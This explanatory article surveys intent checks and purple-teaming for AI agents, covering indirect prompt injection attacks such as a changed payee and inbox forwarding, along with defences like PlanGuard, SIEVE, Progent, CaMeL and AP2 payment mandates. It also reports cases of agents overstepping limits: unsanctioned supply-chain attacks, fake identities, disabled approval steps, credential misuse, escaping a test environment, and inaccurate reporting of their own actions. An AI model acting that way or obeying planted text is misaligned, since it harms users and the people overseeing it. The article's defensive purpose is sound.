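# Purple-teaming and intent checks for AI agents: comparing what the user asked for with what the agent is about to do

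## What can go wrong when an AI agent acts for a user?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, open a file, run a program or move money. Because an agent acts as well as writes, a mistake can lose its user's money or data before anyone reads its output. An intent check guards against such mistakes by comparing each action the agent proposes, before it runs, with what the user asked for. Purple-teaming is a practice from computer security in which the attackers and defenders of a system work together, and it can be used to find and fix weaknesses in a safeguard.

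### The agent loop

Take a user who types, "Pay this month's electricity bill from the invoice in my inbox." The agent has four tools. It can search email, read a file, send money, and forward an email with a covering note. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTARMOR*, break the working cycle of a typical agent into five steps, which for this request look like this:

1. The model receives the user's request together with a system prompt, in which the developer sets out the agent's role and its tools.
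2. The model writes a line of reasoning about what to do next: find the invoice. Some agents skip this step or hide it.
3. The model produces a tool call, meaning the name of a function with particular arguments. Here it is an email search for "electricity invoice".
4. Ordinary software runs the function and returns the result, a message from the supplier with a PDF attached.
5. The result joins the text that the model works from, and the cycle starts again at step 2.

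On the second round the agent reads the PDF and finds an amount, a due date and an account number. On the third it sends the money. Then it writes a reply that contains no tool call, and the run ends.

Between steps 3 and 4, the agent has written the call but it has not yet run, so a check can still stop it. The user never gave the amount or the account number, so the agent had to take both from a document somebody else wrote. Many useful tasks also depend on details from other people's documents.

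### Why planted instructions work

A conventional program keeps commands and data apart. When accounting software reads an invoice, the text goes into a field, and nothing in that field can run as a command unless a programmer has made an error. A language model has no such partition. Its input at each step is one long text, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write as

Hₜ = (s, tᵤ, a₁…aₜ₋₁, o₁…oₜ₋₁)

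Here s is the system prompt, tᵤ is the user's task, the a's are the agent's earlier actions, and the o's are observations, which are the results the tools returned. The system prompt and the task come from trusted people, but the observations can come from anyone who can send an email or put up a web page.

Developers mark where each part of the input begins, and they train models to give the user's words priority. But the markers are part of the same text, and the priority is a learned tendency that no separate software enforces. An imperative sentence in an invoice looks much like one from the user, and the model has to work out from context which one to follow. Language models cannot do this reliably, as He and colleagues note, and an attacker can exploit this by planting an instruction where the agent will read it. This attack is called "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker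 never talks to the agent. The planted text stays in the input for every later step, so it can take effect long after the agent first reads it.

How often an injection succeeds depends a good deal on the model. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) analysed logged runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. A prewritten injection compromised the agent in 300 of the 629 attacked runs. In a live pilot with a current agent, none succeeded. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, as significantly more robust to injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can watch the outcome and rewrite the injection hundreds of times is much harder to stop than a prewritten attack, and Shavit did not test against such an attacker.

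### Three ways for the bill to go wrong

Suppose first that a stranger has emailed the user an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and the agent finds that email in its search. The agent complies, and perhaps pays the bill as well. The injection has added an action. Nothing in the request calls for forwarding any email, so anyone who compares the extra call with the request can spot it.

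Now suppose that the injection tells the agent to pay into a different account, under the pretext of a correction to the invoice. The agent searches, reads and pays. The user would expect each of these calls, in this order, and the amount is right. The injection has changed only one argument of one call, the account number, so the money goes to the attacker. This would be hard to spot from the request alone, because the user did not include the right account number and left the agent to look it up.

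The last case has no attacker. The agent reads the invoice, finds that the price has gone up, reasons that the user could save money elsewhere, and forwards the invoice to the supplier with a note cancelling the contract. This is overreach, where the agent goes beyond what the user authorised without anyone prompting it to. A good human assistant might have suggested cancelling, but the agent was wrong to do it unasked. But if the payment had failed, reasonable users would probably disagree about whether trying again from the user's savings account would finish the job or exceed it.

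These failures differ from jailbreaks, the better-known attack on language models, in which a user tries to talk a model into something harmful, such as giving advice on building a weapon. In a jailbreak the request itself is harmful, so the model only needs to refuse. Refusal is a poor answer to injection, as He and colleagues point out. An agent that halts at the first suspicious sentence keeps the inbox private but leaves the bill unpaid, and anyone who can email the user could stop the agent from working. The agent has to ignore the planted instruction and still take the amount from the document around it. Similarly, in the overreach case, it should drop the cancellation but still make the payment.

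### Why valid credentials do not help

Passwords and permissions offer little protection here. When the agent sends money to the attacker, it uses the access the user gave it. The bank's software checks whether the login is genuine and whether the account holder has allowed payments, and both are true.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone has tricked it into using its legitimate permissions to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. In the textbook example, a compiler (a program that translates source code) has permission to write to a computer system's billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills.

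An AI agent is unusually easy to turn into a "confused deputy", a program tricked into misusing its access, because plain prose is enough to trick it. Wang and colleagues note that developers also tend to give agents unconstrained access to tools. Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email containing a prompt injection and have the assistant pass private data to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything. The assistant already had access to the data, so it did not need to steal a password.

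Restricting an agent's permissions solves part of the problem. An agent with no tool for forwarding email cannot forward the inbox. But an agent that pays bills needs permission to send money, and the same permission lets it pay the wrong payee. A permission system cannot block only the wrong payment, because it has no record of which payment the user wanted.

### Overreach in 2026

Overreach, unlike injection, doesn't involve an attacker. Two cases from September 2026, both about OpenAI's Astra models, suggest that it is a real risk.

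The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked GPT-6 Astra to complete cybersecurity evaluations. In 29.2% of the runs, the model carried out a full supply-chain attack on software projects outside the task, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use. Without being asked to, Astra wrote such code, created fake identities to submit it, and in some runs disputed accurate security reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs. GPT-5.5 completed none, but it was tested on a smaller set of tasks.

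The testers then stated more plainly that anything they had not listed was out of scope. On the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The vague limit in the original instructions therefore seems to have caused much of the trouble, but clarifying it did not stop the attacks altogether. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It only received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated that reply as approval, even after noting that no human had written it, so asking first is a weak protection if the agent also decides what counts as an answer.

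For the tests in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the testers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity. The 29.2% therefore measures what the model attempts without those filters, not how often the product that people use would do the same. Language models also simulated the whole environment. Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation and acted differently, which AISI names as the main limitation.

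Agents have overreached outside simulations too. Earlier in 2026, AISI ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack, but OpenAI notes that it had no explicit instructions on how they could and could not use the open internet. Again, the agents crossed a limit that the people in charge intended but had not fully written down.

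In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's risks, OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. The company simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its programming agent, and flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* lists 34 such flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it turned off the approval step for each action and then scheduled an automation.

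These results are compatible with AISI's. AISI built its tests around a kind of failure already known from earlier incidents, with the filters off, while OpenAI sampled ordinary programming work. Overreach looks rare in OpenAI's sample, at about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks for Astra, and far more common in AISI's tests. Even one serious flag per 1,600 tasks would add up to many in a product with millions of users.

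The other case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 but shelved in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had authority for without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Inaccurate disclosure makes the overreach worse, because a user who relies on the agent's closing summary may never learn of the extra action. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the decision between keeping the model within bounds and having it persist when a task gets hard, which OpenAI also wanted. For example, a persistent agent whose payment fails may try another payment method that the user did not approve.

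OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had by then also resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, with their internet access cut off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the new model's ability to break into a simulated company network, but not whether it stays within the scope of what it was asked to do.

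### Intent checks and purple-teaming

An intent check tests, before a tool call runs, whether the call serves the user's request. In Shavit's example, a user asks who else is invited to a networking event and wants their email addresses and a summary. A language model first draws up a plan from the request and the list of available tools, and the plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains an injected instruction to email an outsider. When the agent tries to send the email, the check blocks the call because it isn't in the plan, while the two legitimate lookups go through. The injection cannot add steps to the plan because the plan was complete before the agent read anything.

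A check of this kind would stop the agent from forwarding the inbox, since paying a bill does not require forwarding email, and from cancelling the contract. It would miss the changed payee if the plan listed only tools, because sending money is on the list and the agent had to look up the account number.

Purple-teaming is meant to find and fix gaps like that one. A red team attacks the system, a blue team defends it, and in purple-teaming they work together to turn each successful attack into a tested defence. For the electricity bill, the red team might report that a changed payee gets past the check. The blue team might then have the check compare the account number with those the user has paid before. Together they would rerun the attack along with a batch of ordinary bills, because users would soon switch off a check that blocked every new supplier. He et al. apply the same idea to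 the agent itself by collecting injections that worked and training the model to ignore them while it finishes the user's task.

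## What counts as the user's intent, and how is it recorded?

An intent check needs a record of what the user wants. A user might type, "Pay this month's electricity bill from the invoice in my inbox." This request doesn't specify a tool, payee or amount, and it doesn't forbid anything. Before a check can use the request, the developer, a language model or the user, if asked, has to work out what it implies.

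User intent is what the user wants done, including the steps and limits that the request implies but does not state. A check has to distinguish this from what the company running the agent allows, which may be less than the user wants, and from what the agent is working towards, which may be something else.

### What a request leaves out

The most obvious gap in a request is a necessary step that the user left out. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks to see all of today's calendar events. The agent cannot query the calendar without a date, so it first calls a tool that returns the current date. The user never mentioned that tool and may not know it exists, but a check that blocked it would also block the task. Wang and colleagues count such a step as part of the request if it is logically necessary for what the user asked. In the electricity bill example, that includes opening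 the PDF but not cancelling the contract.

Requests leave out values too. If a user asks the agent to book the hotel with the highest rating, the agent has to look up the ratings to find out which hotel that is. The choice of tool can also depend on data. If the user says to reschedule a pickup when the flight is more than two hours late and otherwise to confirm it, both calls fit the request, and only the flight's status shows which one is right. With the electricity bill, the user wants to pay the amount on the invoice, so a check that sees only the request can establish where the amount should come from but not what it should be.

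Users leave some limits unstated because they are obvious. A user who asks an agent to pay a bill doesn't want it paid twice, paid from a pension fund, or shared with other people. No one could list every such limit in advance, but writing down the important ones helps, as it did when AISI clarified the scope of its tests for GPT-6 Astra.

The operator, the company that deploys the agent, also sets limits. Wang and colleagues describe an email agent that has a money-transfer tool, although its system prompt restricts it to email tools. One of their rules forbids a transfer if the agent's role is email and any argument comes from a source below the highest level of trust. This rule stops an injection hidden in an email, but as written it would allow a transfer that the user typed out in full, because the user's own words carry the highest trust. A check on user intent would also allow the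 transfer, since the user asked for it. The operator's ban on transfers therefore needs separate enforcement.

An agent can also pursue exactly the goal someone gave it and still do things nobody wanted. The technology advisory firm Forrester cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's models were pursuing a benchmark objective when they escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Forrester interprets the hacking as a means of achieving that objective.

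Forrester divides intent into five layers:

- **Maker intent:** what the developer designed the agent to do.
- **Organisational intent:** why the company deployed it.
- **Role intent:** what a person in a given job should be able to ask of it.
- **User intent:** what the person is trying to accomplish.
- **Agent intent:** the course of action that the agent selected.

This industry scheme sorts failures into layers, but it doesn't show that anyone can reliably tell the layers apart in a real incident. It helps separate an employee's wish to pay a bill from a company rule that people in that job can't make payments. But it puts the words of the request, the implied steps and the unspoken limits into the single layer of user intent, and an intent check deals mostly with that layer.

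### Requests that strain the definition

**Vague requests.** A request can have several reasonable readings, each of which permits different calls. *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, published by Auth0, a company that sells login and authorisation software, gives the example "Schedule a meeting". The user may want only a calendar invitation, or the agent may also need to check when people are free, book a room and post a message on Slack. Auth0 describes translating what a user says into what they meant to authorise as an unsolved problem. If the user mentions "the design channel" and the system can't match it to a real channel, Auth0 recommends blocking the call and asking the user to be more specific, because allowing access to every channel would defeat the purpose of limiting the agent to what the user intended. An agent that asked about every detail would save nobody any time, so it makes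 sense to ask mainly when the readings carry different risks.

Suppose the agent pays the bill and then moves the invoice to the folder where the user keeps paid ones. Most users would be pleased, but the payment didn't require this step, so it fails the test of logical necessity. If the check allowed anything the user might welcome, it would have to guess, and it could allow the agent to cancel a contract because some users might welcome that too. A cautious compromise is to allow an unrequested step only if the user can easily undo it and it affects nobody else. Filing an email qualifies. Cancelling a contract doesn't, but the agent can suggest it and leave the decision to the user.

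Users sometimes add to a task midway. Suppose a user asks for a meeting, then asks the agent to send the agenda too. The second message is as trustworthy as the first, but the record of the task covers only the calendar. Developers can keep such records narrow and require a new approval for every afterthought, or make them broader and give the agent back the permissions that the record was meant to remove. When the user is at the keyboard, the system can ask them. For agents that run in the background, Auth0 suggests a standard called CIBA, under which the system sends an approval request to the user's phone or other device and waits. The separate channel matters because someone could also send an email falsely claiming that the user has changed their mind.

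**Delegated authority.** The hardest requests are ones like "do what this email asks". Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells the agent to deploy a program by following the instructions in its README file. The user has given the file authority over the agent, probably without having read it. Their defence, AgentArmor, lets the operator allow or forbid such requests. Forbidding them catches more attacks, but allowing them lets the agent finish more ordinary tasks, many of which depend on this kind of delegation. Most of the attacks that AgentArmor missed involved such requests, including one to follow a landlord's notice precisely.

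Neither setting matches what the user probably means. Someone who tells an agent to follow a README wants the program installed. They would accept unfamiliar installation commands, but not an instruction to email passwords to a stranger. A better record would say that the agent may follow the README only to install the program. Wang and colleagues planned to add a test of whether delegated instructions fit the original request, but had not built it.

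### Plans, rules and task records

The simplest record is the request itself. It keeps everything the user said, including conditions such as "if the flight is late". But only a person or a language model can check a tool call against it, and two readers may disagree. The record also lacks any steps and limits the user didn't mention.

A reference plan is a list or graph of the actions expected for a request, including the steps the user only implied. For the electricity bill, the steps might be to search email, read a file, and send money. The plan can fix the order of the steps and record that the amount should come from the file, but it cannot contain an account number that the agent has yet to find. Similarly, it cannot list the steps of a delegated request, because they are in a document that the planner has not seen, as Wang and colleagues point out about systems that plan first and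 act later.

Machine-readable rules suit limits that apply however the agent carries out a task. A rule can cap a payment at €200, or allow the agent to send a file's contents only to recipients in a privileged group. Ordinary software applies such rules the same way every time. However, somebody has to write them, and they can't express a condition like "unless something looks odd". A fixed set of rules won't anticipate every task, so some systems use a language model to turn each request into rules. Those rules are precise, but they may not match what the user meant.

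A task record also limits how long permissions last. In Auth0's version, before the agent starts, the application uses a language model to select which of the available tools the request needs. For a meeting with the design team, the model selects the tool that creates calendar events. The application then writes three entries to an authorisation database: the agent carrying out the task, the user who started it, and the tool the task may use. Software checks these entries before each tool call, and the application deletes them when the task ends. A record can also set a time limit, cap the number of calls or restrict the task to a particular resource, such as one Slack channel.

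For the electricity bill, such a record could permit email searches, file reading and payments for an hour. That would prevent a second payment tomorrow, but the agent could still pay the wrong account today unless the record also named the payee. Auth0 warns that permissions outlive the task if their deletion fails. In its sample code, the tool check tests only whether any of the agent's open tasks includes the tool, so an agent with two open tasks could use one task's tools for the other.

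All of these records can exist without the user seeing them. A developer who writes as embesozzi describes a commercial system in which the user signs the plan. For example, a user asks for new access keys for every service account in a company's live systems. The agent lists every operation it plans to perform, including who will act, what they will do, to which resource, and in what context. The user approves the whole list with one passkey, a login credential tied to a device, and software then blocks anything outside the list.

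A signed plan gives much better evidence of consent than an inferred one, but it has to be complete when the user signs it. In embesozzi's example, the plan's first step is to look up the service accounts, but the plan already names the two accounts whose keys will change. In practice, the agent might have to look them up first and then ask for the signature. The electricity bill example raises the same problem, because the account number is in an email.

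### Signing conditions in advance

One way round this is for the user to sign conditions that the eventual payment must meet. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard announced in September 2025, takes this approach. The original specification, version 0.1, had an Intent Mandate for purchases the agent would make while the user was absent. It could record the payer and payee, the permitted payment methods, a description of what to buy, an expiry time, and a "prompt playback", the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language.

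The current version, 0.2, which came out in April 2026 according to the vendor Eco, has no Intent Mandate. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, two mandates replace it. An open Checkout Mandate limits what the agent may buy and from whom, and an open Payment Mandate limits the payment. "Open" means that the user has approved conditions but the agent has not yet tied them to a particular purchase. The agent must still repeat its understanding back to the user, but neither mandate has a defined field for recording that understanding. The new version loses some nuance, but software can test its conditions.

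The process runs as follows:

1. The agent drafts both mandates from the user's request.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model involved, shows the drafts to the user. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint.
3. The trusted surface signs the mandates with the user's key. They include the agent's public key, so that another program can't use them.
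4. The user leaves. The agent puts together a purchase, and the merchant signs a description of it.
5. The agent signs two closed mandates, which refer to that exact purchase, and sends them along with the open ones.
6. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, tests the payment against the user's conditions before releasing the means to pay. The merchant tests the purchase in the same way.

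In one variant, the company that provides the agent holds the signing key instead of the user, so everyone else has to trust that the company asked the user.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. It requires the tests in step 6 to run in deterministic code, even if the merchant uses a language model for other work. A condition that the software doesn't recognise counts as failed. The merchant or wallet can then bring the user back to approve the exact purchase.

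For the electricity bill, suppose that the supplier is called Northlight Energy, that the bill usually comes to about €90, and that the user signs before the agent opens the mailbox. The two mandates might contain the following:

| Condition | Value for the electricity bill | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant and payee | Northlight Energy, by name and website | Paying anyone else |
| Item | One electricity bill, for this month | Buying something else from Northlight |
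| Amount | At most €120 | A larger payment |
| Execution date | Between today and the end of the month | A payment scheduled for later |
| Payment method | The user's debit card | Paying from savings |
| Recurrence | None | A second payment |
| Linked purchase | A reference to the Checkout Mandate | Using the payment for another purchase |
| Agent's key | The public key of this agent | Use by another program |
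| Expiry | One hour after signing | Use of a forgotten mandate |

The one-hour lifetime matches the documentation's examples, and the specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. Under this mandate, an injection that changes the payee fails because the wallet refuses to pay an unapproved name. If the bill comes to €130, the payment also fails, and the user has to decide whether to approve it.

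The protection depends on when the agent writes the draft. If it has already read a poisoned invoice, it may put the attacker's name in the payee field, and a hurried user may sign. The specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants. The signature proves that the user approved certain conditions, but not that the conditions were sensible or that the user understood them. Even the documentation gets a condition wrong. It defines amount limits in whole cents, but one example sets a maximum of 100.50 US dollars, which would be about a dollar if the number were read as cents. The opposite mistake could produce a validly signed mandate with a limit a hundred times too high.

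AP2 also covers only payments. The mandate for the electricity bill would not stop the agent from forwarding the inbox or writing to the supplier to cancel the contract. Developers can define new types of condition, but each one needs an exact method of evaluation, which rules out "ask me if the price has gone up for no good reason". The supplier would also have to provide a signed description of the purchase, and a PDF attached to an email is not one. The item condition needs an identifier for the bill, which the user is unlikely to have before the agent finds it.

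Alternatively, the user can approve the exact payment once the agent has found it. No conditions are necessary, because the user sees the payee and amount on the screen. But the user has to be available and notice a wrong name, and for a monthly bill this saves little effort over paying it by hand.

### The dispute over intent-based access control

Security vendors and consultants have started to promote these ideas as "intent-based access control". Conventional access control grants permissions based on a person's job or on attributes such as department and location. Auth0 argues that neither approach has a built-in way to represent a task that begins and ends.

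Banerjee (2026), in *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough*, makes the case with an incident at a large retailer. An automation agent had permission to read transaction records and to write to a staging ledger, a holding area for accounts. It combined these permissions in a way no human would have approved, and a reconciliation process went wrong badly enough to attract regulators' attention. Nobody had stolen a password or broken a firewall rule. Banerjee has also seen companies use a single agent identity, with the same standing permissions, for eight workflows with very different levels of risk.

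Banerjee proposes that access control should check whether the agent has declared its task in a cryptographically verifiable form, whether its actions so far match the usual pattern for that task, and whether the permission it requests is within the minimum the task needs. The agent's credentials would encode the task and expire when it ends. The retailer's case shows why permissions alone are not enough, but it is one anonymous case, and he gives no measurements of how well the remedy works.

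One objection is that "intent" has no agreed definition, and the vendors' own pages support it. Banerjee concedes that "intent-based" can sound abstract to the point of uselessness. Auth0 defines intent as the specific thing the user asked for, translated into temporary permissions. embesozzi treats the sequence of actions in a plan as the intent, while Banerjee relies on a task that the agent declares. Forrester defines intent as a relationship between an objective, its constraints and the path the agent takes, and insists that a prompt is not intent. These differences affect what a product would block. Suppose the agent that should pay the electricity bill declares its task as "manage the household's energy contract" and then cancels the contract. A system that relied on the declaration would allow the cancellation, while one that started from the user's words would block it.

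The other objection is that inferred intent is weak ground for authorisation. One of AP2's principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", on the grounds that trust can't rest only on interpreting a language model's ambiguous output. Auth0 accepts that inference is imprecise but replies that the enforcement check provides the real security boundary, however the application arrived at the permissions. That answers only half of the objection, because enforcement holds the agent to the inferred permissions even if they are wrong. In Auth0's example of an attack, the user asks for a meeting, and a malicious instruction to export the contact list arrives in the same text. A language model that read that text to decide which tools the task needed might include the export tool, and the enforcement check would then permit the theft.

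How much this matters depends on how the system uses its guess about the user's intent. If the user has allowed payments and the system wrongly infers that a task needs none, it can block a legitimate payment, but it can't let through anything the existing permissions would have stopped. If the system uses inference to grant new access, a mistake gives the agent powers that nobody chose to give it. The system can reasonably narrow permissions based on inference, but it should get the user's explicit approval before granting new access.

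## How does a check compare an action with a plan made in advance?

An attacker who plants text in an invoice can only influence what happens after the agent reads it. If the system writes its plan for paying the electricity bill before the agent reads the invoice, using only the user's request and the list of tools, nothing in the invoice can add a step to the plan, however persuasive the planted text is. This is true whether the plan is a list of tool calls, a graph, a set of rules or a program.

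Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an early version of this idea. The pattern splits an assistant into one language model that plans and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools, which makes the assistant less flexible. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, praises a paper by eleven researchers who openly accept this limitation. Their designs constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks", which they consider a worthwhile trade-off.

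### PlanGuard's reference set

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, use an unordered set of expected tool calls. Their check works as follows:

1. The user's request goes to the agent and also to a separate language model, the isolated planner. The planner sees the request and the tool definitions, and nothing else.
2. The planner writes the reference set. Each entry is a tool name with its arguments.
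3. The agent starts work. Each time it proposes a call, PlanGuard captures the call and the reasoning that the agent wrote before it.
4. If the call is identical to an entry in the set, it runs.
5. If the tool doesn't appear in the set at all, PlanGuard blocks the call.
6. If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, another language model, the intent verifier, decides. It sees the request, the reference set, the call and the agent's reasoning.

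Step 6 is included because language models rarely write the same value the same way twice. The planner might write a date as "last_week" and the agent might write "lastweek", so an exact comparison would block a harmless call.

For the electricity bill, the set would probably contain an email search, a file read and a payment. If a stranger's email leads the agent to try to forward the inbox, step 5 blocks the call because forwarding isn't in the set. Step 5 also stops the agent from cancelling the contract, which it would do by forwarding the invoice with a note. Gong and Deng designed PlanGuard against injection, but this comparison doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the call.

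The changed payee is harder to catch. The payment tool is in the set, so step 5 lets the call through to the verifier with an account number that the planner could not have had. The same would be true of the genuine payment, so the verifier cannot reliably distinguish the two without access to the invoice. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limitation with almost the same example, "Pay the bill in the email", and plan to add rules that extract such details from documents.

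The set also doesn't track how many times each entry has been matched. If the user asks the agent to send Anna €90 and the planner can specify every detail of the payment, a second identical payment would match the entry too, and nothing in the published algorithm would stop it.

Only the planner is isolated from outside data. The verifier reads tool arguments and reasoning from an agent that may already have read the attacker's text. Gong and Deng argue that an attacker would struggle to get a persuasive message to the verifier, because the agent would have to copy it into a tool argument and tools reject malformed dates or amounts. This seems right for an account number, but it is less convincing for the body of an email, which can contain any text, or for the agent's reasoning, which has no fixed format. They did not test such an attack.

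### Intent graphs

In the graph behind Shavit's audit, each node contains a goal, the tools the agent may use for it, and conditions on those tools' arguments. Arrows show which goals must come before others. The language model that writes the graph may restrict an argument only if the request determines its value. If the user says to email Anna, software can check that the recipient is Anna. But a request to pay the electricity bill doesn't determine the account number, so the graph leaves it unrestricted and the changed payee passes the check. In Shavit's tests, 61% of the nodes left their arguments unrestricted.

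For each call, ordinary software looks for a goal that permits the tool and whose prerequisites are complete, then tests the conditions on the arguments. It blocks a call if the tool is missing from the plan or comes too early, and flags a call that fails a condition. This takes about six millionths of a second. Two further tests, one for calls that would unlock administrative powers and one for text reused from a recently rejected call, caught very little.

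Many of the legitimate actions that the check blocked were simple lookups. Shavit therefore sorted the 69 tools in the tests by hand and exempted the 44 that only read the user's own data. An injected mailbox search does no harm unless the agent then sends or changes something, and the audit still checks that later step. The exemption did not increase attack success at the harmful step. Fetching a web page can do harm by itself, because the requested address can carry private data to an attacker's server. When Shavit also exempted web fetches, attack success at the harmful step rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

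Calls that the software flags or blocks can go to a reasoning model, which Shavit calls the guardian. It receives the request, the plan, the earlier calls and the disputed call, but no tool results, so planted text can reach it only through the arguments. With the exemption in place, it approved about a quarter of the legitimate calls still in dispute and none of the harmful ones. The guardian can't help with the changed payee, though, because it isn't shown where an account number came from.

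Liang, Hu and colleagues address that problem directly in *SIEVE*, a paper they first released in December 2025 and revised in 2026. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the document contains both the right account and an instruction to pay a "service fee" to another one. SIEVE's graph gives each argument one of three sources:

- **Literal:** a value in the request, such as an amount of $50.
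- **Field:** a named field in the result of an earlier step.
- **Output:** somewhere in the result of an earlier step, at a place the planner can't specify.

Software can check literals and fields but not outputs. A call passes if it matches exactly one step that is ready and not yet complete, and every argument equals the value the software looked up. Any other call goes to a second layer for judgement. For example, a call to pay an extra "service fee" would go to the second layer because the agent has already completed the payment step.

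Whether SIEVE can detect a changed payee depends on the invoice's format. If a billing system returns a record with an account field, SIEVE can detect an account number that the agent took from somewhere else, such as a covering email. If the attacker can alter the field, the false number passes the check. If the invoice is free text in a PDF, the payment goes to the second layer whether or not it is genuine.

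The second layer computes a score:

S = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Relevance is the similarity between the request and the agent's justification for the call. A language model scores necessity, which is whether the user's task needs the action. Source reliability and risk were preset values in the tests. SIEVE approves a call that scores at least 0.8, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between.

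The necessity score determines the outcome in most cases. A call that scores 0 for necessity can get an overall score of at most 0.3, so SIEVE always blocks it. SIEVE gives money transfers the maximum risk of 1, so even a payment with perfect relevance and source scores needs a necessity score of at least 0.86 for SIEVE to allow it without asking the user.

Unlike Shavit's guardian, the model that scores necessity can read the tool results. Reading the invoice may let it detect that the "correction" is suspicious, but the attacker's text can also mislead it.

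### Rules written for each request

Some systems turn the request into rules about tools and their arguments. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes one called Conseca. A language model writes its rules from the request, the tool documentation and any context the developer trusts. If Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the rules allow it to send emails only from her account, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line. They forbid deleting emails. Each rule has a plain-language explanation that people can review, and ordinary software enforces the rules.

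The trusted context makes the rules more precise. For example, if the context includes the team's address, the model can restrict emails to that address rather than to the company's whole domain. But the context also gives attackers another way to inject instructions, because even an email address can contain one, as Tsai and Bagdasarian point out. Their prototype also trusts file names, and a user who saves an attachment often keeps the name the sender chose.

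Conseca keeps its rules fixed for the whole task, while *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) allows them to change along the way. In the paper's main example, the user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list, which calls for a summary of recent emails on Slack.

1. A language model writes the first policy from the request. It permits only a search for that email.
2. After a tool call, the model decides whether the policy might need an update. It makes this decision without seeing the result of the call. If the answer is yes, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
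3. An SMT solver, a program that settles questions of logic, compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Otherwise it is an expansion.
4. A narrowing takes effect automatically. An expansion needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen in advance.

Once the agent has read the list, letting it read other emails and post on Slack is an expansion, while limiting its posts to the user's own Slack account is a narrowing. If one of the other emails contains an injection and the model proposes permission to send the inbox to a stranger, that is also an expansion, so an approver can refuse it.

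*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because planted text in a tool result might lead the update to loosen the policy. The approval rule addresses this if the approver checks carefully, but it doesn't cover updates that narrow the policy in a harmful way. Suppose the first policy for the electricity bill allows payments to any account because nobody knows the right one yet. The agent reads a tampered invoice, and the model that updates the policy restricts payments to the attacker's account. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so it takes effect without approval and blocks payment to the real supplier.

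The remedy is to block all payments until the payee is known. Adding the payee's account then expands the agent's permissions, and the user can inspect that change. Shi and colleagues tested a version with human review in which the reviewer did not allow money transfers whose recipient was left open.

### CaMeL's program and labels

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, goes further and writes the whole task as a program before reading anything. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A "privileged" language model sees the user's request and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. A "quarantined" model extracts information from outside data but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the electricity bill, a simplified version might be:

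```
message = search_email("electricity invoice")
invoice = read_file(message.attachment)
bill = extract(invoice, "account number and amount")
send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The quarantined model carries out the third line. The model that wrote the program never receives the invoice. The program has no line that forwards the inbox or cancels the contract, so the agent can't do either, whatever the documents contain.

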